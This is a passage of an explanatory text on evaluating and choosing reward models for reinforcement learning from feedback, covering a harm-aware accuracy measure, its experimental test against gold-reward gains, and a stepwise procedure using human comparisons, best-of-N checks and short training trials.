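Shang and colleagues found support for part of the theory when they trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only responses that followed both could teach it both. This happened with only some pairs of instructions, so partial credit isn't always a mistake.

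### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues used these ideas to modify ranking accuracy. Let V(x) be the average score that the reward model gives to the policy's own responses to prompt x. Then

harm-aware accuracy = share of items where the highest-scoring wrong response scores below max{r(x, correct), V(x)}.

Suppose V(x) is 0.4, the correct response scores 0.1 and a wrong one scores 0.3. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a mistake, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because the wrong response scores below V(x) and training would still push the policy away from it. If the correct response scored 0.5 and the wrong one 0.6, both measures would count a mistake.

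Harm-aware accuracy is never lower than ordinary accuracy, and it can overrate a reward model. A reward model that scored every benchmark response below the policy's average score would get 100%, even if it ranked them all backwards. The measure also requires sampling from the policy, though this takes far less compute than training the policy.

The researchers tested the measure by training four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, repeating every run three times. They compared each reward model's accuracy with the increase in gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the increase better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant, so neither measure reliably predicted the increase. Giving more weight to responses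 that the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help.

They also calculated the regret from choosing the most accurate reward model. If the best reward model raised the gold reward by 0.50 and the most accurate one raised it by 0.40, the regret would be 20%. Choosing by harm-aware accuracy instead typically led to lower regret.

The gold reward was again ArmoRM, which scored only 66.5% on RewardBench 2, so a reward model could be penalized for being right where ArmoRM was wrong. The pattern was similar with a different gold model and with a GPT model as the judge, so a quirk of ArmoRM is a less likely explanation. But no people judged the policies, so the experiment didn't test how well either measure predicts human approval.

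### Choosing a reward model for a particular policy

Benchmarks are most useful for ruling out weak reward models. A developer can start with scores in the domains closest to the intended use, drop the low-scoring models and ignore small differences among the rest. For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues' results support training a new reward model from the same starting model as the policy, on prompts like those the policy will be given.

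The next step is to test the candidate reward models on the developer's own prompts and policy. People can compare pairs of the policy's responses, and the developer can check how often each reward model agrees with them. With 300 pairs, an accuracy of 70% would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The developer can also use these responses to check how much each reward model's scores vary between responses to the same prompt. If the scores are nearly equal, training is likely to be slow, or noisy if the scores are standardised.

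Best-of-N is a quick check on which responses each reward model selects. The developer generates 16 responses to each of 300 prompts once, and every candidate reward model can score the same 4,800 responses. People then need to compare responses only for the prompts on which two reward models pick different ones. This test should reveal obvious faults, such as favoring padded responses, but it can't predict everything about training, because best-of-16 moves the policy by at most about 1.8 nats of KL divergence and ignores the distances between scores.

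The two or three best candidates can then go into a short training trial with the same prompts, algorithm and settings. People should compare the resulting policies on new prompts, at points in training that the developer fixed in advance, because picking the best point from each run would hide early declines. Small differences take many votes to detect. An 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, like that of the best policy in Frick and colleagues' study, requires about 660 votes. The developer should also test the policies on questions with known answers, since people can approve of convincing mistakes.

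A developer who changes the policy should repeat the trial. When Raychev and colleagues used the same 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge to train two policies, the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one at around step 130. A short trial can also favour a reward model that improves the policy quickly but later makes it worse, so human comparisons need to continue throughout the full training run.
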